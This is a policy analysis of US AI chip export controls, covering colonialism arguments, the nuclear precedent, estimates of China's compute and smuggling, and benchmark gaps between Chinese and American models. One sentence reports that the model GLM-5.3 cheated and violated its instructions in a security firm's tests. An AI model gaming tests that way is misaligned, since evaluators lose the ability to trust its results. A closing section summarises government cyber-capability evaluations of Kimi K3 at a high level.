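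The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property legally obliges rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Malaysia, Brazil and India are too rich to qualify. A government can meet the duty with training grants without licensing any chips, and the agreement has a security exception much like the one for trade in goods. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants a stronger duty. Its *Cultural Rights* says that rules on AI should require technology transfer without restrictive intellectual property barriers.

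The literature on digital colonialism is mostly about companies. Michael Kwet argued in 2019, with South Africa as his main case, that American firms gain power over other societies by owning the software, cloud services and networks those societies use. The same year, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compared the collection of personal data to the seizure of land. Both works predate the chip controls and contain little about licensing, so they support the claims about dependence and extraction mainly as complaints about concentrated markets.

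*Silicon Borders* offers three arguments that don't depend on the history of empire. The first, from the philosopher Aaron James, is that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. The second draws on the political theorist Charles Beitz and treats computing power like a natural resource that an interdependent world should share fairly. The third, from Laura Valentini's work, is that coercive economic arrangements must be justifiable to the people who live under them.

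The argument from coercion depends on whether the United States is withholding its own goods or interfering in other people's trade. A person who keeps a car instead of selling it has not coerced the would-be buyer. But BIS also stops a Taiwanese factory from selling to a willing Chinese customer, which is interference. *Silicon Borders* accepts that security concerns can justify some restrictions, but it objects to "balancing" justice against security because some claims of justice may be strict requirements.

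### The nuclear precedent

Both supporters and critics of the controls compare them with the rules on nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sees the chip controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime".

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being, but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

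India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common guidelines for nuclear sales and now has 48 member governments. The group is not part of the treaty, and many countries resented it. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a UN report that collected governments' views, gives their case in detail. In it, Pakistan described "supplier cartels" whose rules bind outsiders who have no say in them. Without naming India, it said the group had exempted one country from its guidelines in 2008, which freed that country's domestic uranium for weapons. Writing a few months before the first chip rule, Pakistan expected the same discrimination to do more damage as AI and other new technologies developed.

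Egypt's complaint carries more weight than Pakistan's because Egypt joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan never did, and its leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Egypt quoted the treaty's requirement that safeguards avoid hampering members' "economic or technological development" and asked for supplier groups to be open to every state.

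Australia answered that there was no evidence of cooperation in these groups ever blocking a peaceful export. Cuba gave examples of blocked medical and laboratory supplies, but attributed the blocks to the American embargo, which also covers foreign medical technology with more than 10 per cent American parts. The Philippines, itself an American colony until 1946, did not consider the multilateral groups an undue restriction and based its own control list on European ones. However, it was writing about groups that many governments had joined, whereas the United States writes the chip rules alone.

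The nuclear comparison fits chips best on the complaint that buyers have no voice. In both cases, a few suppliers control a technology with civilian and military uses, write the rules among themselves, and make exceptions for favoured parties. Chip buyers are worse off than nuclear buyers in one respect, because no treaty promises them anything. Brazil, for example, would gain no right to chips even if it prevented every case of diversion.

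The closest the United States has come to promising to share AI technology is a commercial export programme. In March 2026, according to Fudan University (2026), the US Commerce Department invited American companies to propose full packages of AI technology for export. The programme resembles Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's December 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under supervision, more than it resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Washington can withdraw it at any time.

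The comparison with the nuclear rules fails in other ways, some of which help the United States. Developing countries gave up nothing in exchange for chips, so Washington has not broken a promise to them. The nuclear rules also rely on a physical difference that inspectors can measure. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Chips have no equivalent difference, because the same H100 can read hospital scans or pick military targets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the chip controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips after the sale, but provide no way to do it. Officials would need a way to make those checks before they could offer chips in exchange for inspections.

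*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an international body could set the rules for chip exports and take development into account. That would answer Pakistan's complaint about having no voice. But a body that gave every state a vote would be unlikely to keep chips from China, which is Washington's main aim.

### Whether "colonial" is the right word

The charge that the controls are colonial is weakest in China's case. China has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, makes its own AI chips and restricts exports of rare earths that other countries need. China also benefits from the argument. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo that China should "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities", which would presumably also win customers for Chinese technology. The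 *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links peaceful technology to the right to development but defends every state's right to control dual-use exports, which also protects China's own controls.

China's interest does not make the complaint false, and more countries have come to vote with China. The UN General Assembly first adopted the resolution in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. By December 2024 the vote was 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. The number of opponents did not change, so the net gain of 27 votes came from countries that had abstained or not voted. These votes are weak evidence about chips in particular, because the text mentions neither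 AI nor chips. In the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), members objected more generally to "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of peaceful technology.

Many governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have also tried to get American chips instead of rejecting the system that rations them. This shows that they value the chips, but it is less clear that they accept the terms, since a country with no equally good supplier might sign almost anything. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected middle-tier countries to move slowly away from American control without openly rebelling.

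The most basic objection to calling the controls colonial is that colonial powers ruled people who had no say in their own government. Britain taxed India, wrote its laws and jailed its politicians. The United States does nothing like this to Malaysia when it blocks chip sales there. Malaysia can still buy from Huawei, tax American data centres or turn them away.

Critics can reply that colonial powers withheld industry too. In 1750 Britain banned new steel furnaces in its American colonies. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, described a "neo-colonialism" in which a state is formally independent while outsiders direct its economy. Parts of the chip rules resemble this more than a simple refusal to sell does. A Malaysian data centre with American chips needs Washington's permission before it rents large amounts of compute to Chinese firms, and BIS has threatened import restrictions against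 governments that tolerate evasion. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using certain Huawei chips could break American law, which weakens the reply that Malaysia can simply buy from Huawei. The rules on third countries such as Malaysia are therefore at least arguably neo-colonial, though "colonial" is still a poor description of the controls on China.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Licensing records would be the most useful evidence for testing the claim that the controls block development. The United States told the UN in 2022 that it had refused only a single-digit percentage of export applications over the decades. China replied that most of the refused applications came from developing countries, though it gave no figures. Even if both statements are true, they don't show how often applications from developing countries are refused. Suppose BIS refused 30 of 1,000 applications,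 and 25 of the 30 came from developing countries. If those countries filed 100 of the applications, a quarter of theirs were refused, which is a serious barrier. If they filed 800, only about 3 per cent were refused.

Critics need data on how often export licences for AI chips are refused and how long applicants wait, for each country except China. Even these data would miss companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. Critics could also compare countries that have similar incomes and electricity supplies but are treated differently under the rules. If the less restricted countries don't build more data centres than the others, the real obstacles are probably money and electricity rather than the controls.

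The claim about unequal status can be judged by whether BIS applies published criteria that a country can meet. Malaysia's place on the list would look like a judgement about diversion if Malaysia could get off it by stopping the smuggling, and if a close American ally with the same record would be on it too. The claim about dependence can be judged by Washington's reasons for withdrawing access. Cutting off a buyer that passed chips to the Chinese military would fit the official purpose of the controls, while cutting off a country during a tariff dispute would support Ahmad's claim.

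## How much computing power the controls deny China

Nobody can observe how many AI chips Chinese companies would have bought without US restrictions, so researchers can only count the compute that China has and compare it with the American total. Even this is hard, because Chinese companies import foreign chips legally, buy Chinese ones, buy foreign chips diverted in breach of the rules, and rent chips located in other countries.

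The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote in April 2026. ChinaTalk wants Washington to make cloud companies report their Chinese customers, so it has some incentive to stress how little is known.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
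| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

To get a chip's value in H100-equivalents, Zakaria divides its peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of an H100. An H20 comes to about 0.15. Chinese companies bought roughly 1,495,000 H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025:

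1,495,000 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents

Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory, so it understates the H20's capability. Measured by memory speed, the same chips would equal at least 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times as many.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started from the compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He reached about 2.8 million too, and the two writers did not compare figures until they had finished. But Corvino admits he guessed a lot and thinks both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

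A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website, according to which China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) An H100 does about one petaflop of 16-bit operations, so if the official total is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If the total is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

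### Legal imports

Zakaria is most confident in the figure for legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose a good deal about their Chinese sales in their accounts. The H20 makes up almost half of the total and the H800 about a quarter. Most of the rest are A100s from before October 2022 and the A800s that replaced them.

The count leaves out H200s, each of which equals one H100-equivalent. If Nvidia's reported sales covered about 120,000 of them, legal imports would rise to 580,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are right, the figure would be over a million, though those chips add nothing to Chinese computing power until someone installs them.

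### Huawei's chips and the parts inside them

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip unit is a distant second. The figures come largely from company reports, and Zakaria doubts that the chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

Much of this compute depends on foreign components. Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processor dies (single pieces of silicon) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of both. It used much of that stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use the rest in 2026.

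After that, Huawei will depend mainly on two Chinese suppliers. One of them, SMIC, makes its processor dies. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

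Yield, the share of dies that work, is another problem for SMIC. SMIC does not publish its yields, but suppose, as an example, that flaws fall at random on a wafer, averaging one per 500 square millimetres. A die of 665 square millimetres then has about a 26 per cent chance of having no flaw, and a die of 400 square millimetres about a 45 per cent chance. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, probably because smaller dies waste less of SMIC's output.

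High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce it at the end of 2025, at about 5,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses an outside forecast that this rate will reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

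Huawei has designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them the 950PR version, which seems to use slower and more plentiful memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. Huawei reserves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at producing the answer. Only about 240,000 of the year's chips would contain high-bandwidth memory made in China.

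### An Ascend chip beside an Nvidia chip

Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, one of the two chips that make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output.

| | Huawei (Ascend 950DT) | Nvidia (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB a second | 8,000 GB a second |
| Price | about $20,000 (a guess) | about $40,000 |
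| Company's AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is worth 3.9 H100s while Huawei's is worth about 0.59, which makes it 6.6 times as fast. The two advantages multiply:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The comparison covers worldwide sales, and most of Nvidia's chips are sold outside China.

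The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, so the 950DT is better for serving users than one would expect from its computing speed. At the prices in the table, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but demand for Huawei's chips may have changed that. In *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), The Straits Times reports that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce.

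Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans a system this year that links 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data between distant chips crosses links that many chips share, so performance depends heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in connecting chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how close it is.

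Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provided, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The forecast depends on Huawei continuing to use high-bandwidth memory in most of its chips, but in 2026 half of them use another type of memory.

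### Huawei's sales claim and the Ascend 960

In February 2026 Huawei announced that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). The claim is believable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a report that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter. That is more than Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Chinese sales in the quarter to October.

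But the claim is about market share and presumably leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent or buy from smugglers. By Zakaria's count, rented and smuggled chips provide about twice as much compute as all of Huawei's chips. Huawei can therefore lead the official market while Chinese companies still do much of their computing on American hardware.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. ServerNews reports that the training version, the 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei promises to double computing power with each generation. The 950DT does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so doubling that would match the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. ABC News' *Huawei unveils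 new chip technologies* (2026) lists the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

Huawei has no trouble finding customers. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei already has a data centre nearby, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

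### Estimates of diverted chips

The highest recent estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power the chips draw, so the conversion depends on how many watts go with each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* equates OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 1,120 watts each:

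1,500,000,000 ÷ 1,120 ≈ 1.34 million H100-equivalents

If the chips were all B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, there would be about 540,000 of them. Assuming less power per H100-equivalent gives a higher total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power more than 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

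SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence private, but the part it has published comes from trade statistics. When a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it shipped the server there, while China records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, so a great deal of Taiwanese hardware must reach China through other countries.

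Much of that could be legal, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues therefore also calculate the average price per unit. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the price jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so these prices are much better evidence of AI chips than the 75-fold gap. But they don't show which chips were inside or whether any particular sale broke the law.

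Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight chips, a common number, China would have received 220,000 chips, equivalent to 220,000 H100s if they were H200s and 550,000 if they were B200s. The published statistics for 2026 therefore support less than half of the 1.34 million. Earlier years could supply some of the rest, but outsiders have to accept much of the figure on trust. A Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in September described the flow of Nvidia's most advanced chips into China as "modest".

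Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses customs records more narrowly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap supports the claim that smuggling is large, but the evidence is not fully independent, because both analyses rely on Chinese customs officers recording goods that the sellers had a reason to hide.

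Other researchers have built estimates from court cases and journalism. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher enforcement, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000, by multiplying the likely number of Chinese sellers by what each might sell in a year. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, an estimate he raised from 240,000 after prosecutors announced a single new case.

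David Feith gave the Senate a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which matches the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The paper's central estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that had gone missing outside China and the other on the black market inside it. The largest unknown is how much smuggling investigators detect. If the known cases involve 100,000 chips that reached China, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

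Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If they moved as many in 2026, its central estimate of the total would now be 1.14 million, not far below the lower conversion of SemiAnalysis's figure.

### Prosecutions, Megaspeed and Nvidia's answer

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 per cent of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the front company's orders went to China, but it explicitly mentions only $510 million worth of servers arriving there. A much smaller case, which ended in a plea deal, involved fewer than 1,800 H100s.

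The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, and its model allows for the chance that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, which is suggestive but doesn't show where the chips are. C4ADS also traced 50 smaller shipments, worth only $13.4 million in total, through other Asian countries.

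The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium also notes reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Nvidia used to say "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since admitted that banned chips leaked to China, according to a headline on *Chips & compute*, a page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The same page lists testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer that the company blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025 and stopped several Supermicro deals because it had doubts about the end users. Nvidia now seems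 to accept that diversion happened but dispute how much it knew and did about it.

### Chips rented abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese companies were free to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and they took advantage of this. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had earlier rented the machines through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, and that its Malaysian supplier then asked it to register in Malaysia.

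Larger companies arranged for whole data centres. The biggest item in Zakaria's estimate is ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, a partnership with the American company Oracle. He also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, and rentals in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia. He then multiplies the total by a factor to account for undiscovered access.

Delays over long distances probably don't make these chips unsuitable for large-scale training, although Zakaria thinks they do. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and the engineers in Malaysia carried their data there in a suitcase. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as another reader of his article pointed out.

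The American government did not know the total either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS did not begin listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips until August 2026, after a run of strong Chinese models. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated that Chinese firms were renting about a million H100-equivalents. ServerNews reports that the institute expected them to be renting 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of 8.8 million from all sources.

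The November rule has probably not reduced that million by much yet, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to comply. Its early effect is on new supply. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold.

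Chinese companies can still use chips located in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations allowed this. The new rule licenses chip shipments abroad, so it presumably does not cover chips that never leave the country. American data centres could take over some of the business that Malaysia loses, although Washington could monitor it more easily there.

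### How much more strict enforcement would deny

If the rule ended all offshore rental and nothing replaced it, the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 would fall by about a third, from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. Rhodium considered a broader crackdown that would also stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. It estimated that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would then be 12 times the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. The ratio would be 7 to 1 if Washington instead let Chinese firms rent from big American cloud companies.

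With US compute assumed to be 84 units in both cases, Chinese firms would have 12 units if they could rent compute and 7 under strict enforcement, or about 40 per cent less. This is a forecast of what further enforcement could achieve, and it excludes any compute the controls have already denied China since 2022.

The effect could also fade, because by 2030 Huawei's output would matter more than US enforcement. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium's ratio rises to 17 by that year if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if it grows quickly.

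### National shares of the world's AI compute

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in China and 72 per cent was in the United States.

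Zakaria's figures roughly reproduce the whole range. He uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million, or 6 per cent of that total. Adding other Chinese chips and diverted ones brings the compute inside China to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. Rented chips raise the total to 2.8 million, or 14 per cent. His full range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is 9 to 24 per cent of the world total.

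China's computing power has grown since then, but so has the rest of the world's. The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. Nvidia alone should add 23 million to the world total that year, bringing it to at least 43 million, so China's share is probably still around a tenth. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

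The American share is more certain, though it also depends on the definition. It is 72 per cent by location and about 80 per cent by ownership. Large American cloud companies own around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 analysis. They also have data centres abroad, and some of their customers are Chinese.

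Less is known about rental than about China's other three sources of computing power. Zakaria's range for diverted chips is proportionally wider, but his range for rented ones depends on a multiplier that is close to a guess. The May analysis puts the rented amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Together with the compute inside China, the low figure would give Chinese firms about 12 per cent of the world total, and the high figure more than half. The high figure is surely far too high, but public data cannot rule it out. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves Chinese-headquartered firms, and none would tell him.

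## Whether less computing power has meant weaker Chinese AI

Chinese companies probably have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models have usually been only months behind the best American ones. Critics of the controls conclude that chips matter less than US policymakers think. Supporters reply that Chinese labs would be level or ahead if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

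### The gap in months

Three organisations publish most of the careful estimates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models for the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them for the British government.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
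| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking skills of open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
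| UK AISI | The same skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The open-weight rows are a fair guide to Chinese AI because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is based on CAISI's finding that it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By these figures, the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 but did not close.

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend on the method used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out that a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months before R1, and o1 had scored 142.7 one month before it. R1 was therefore between one and four months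 behind, and drawing a straight line between the two OpenAI scores puts the gap at about three months. Scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to each country's models.

Points don't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point gap should equal about seven months, but the measured lag is four. Both figures can be right because scores rise in jumps. If an American lab releases a model that scores 8 points higher than its last one, and a Chinese lab matches the old model the next day, the Chinese lab is 8 points behind, but its lag in months is only the time since the old model came out.

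CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI reports the results on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds on any given task. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

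Some better-known figures make the gap look small. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. Percentages like these are hard to interpret. V4 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but that scale has no natural zero, so adding 10,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 4 per cent without changing what the models can do.

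### How benchmarks can mislead

Easy tests understate the difference between models. On a task that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time, CAISI's formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate above 99 per cent, a difference of only about nine points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that the best models now mostly get right, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, where models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

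Developers also choose which test results to publish. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI had kept PortBench private, so DeepSeek could not have trained for it. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. This matters because CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, looked strongest in human judgments and public tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third on a general index, near Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that Kimi K3 answered more accurately overall than the previous Kimi, but that the hallucination rate had risen from 39 to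 51 per cent. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Models can also cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Zhipu's next model violated its instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

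Other problems could make the gap look too large. A model may do badly because the tester has configured it poorly, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own scores. Capability scores also leave out price, and V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But public tests could also make the gap look too small, because they leave out models that companies have not released publicly, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

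### Kimi K3's hacking test

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models at breaking into computers.

One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

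The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the comparison does not use the versions that customers get. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in. Hacking is also only one skill, and CAISI's other results suggest that the gap varies a good deal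 between skills.

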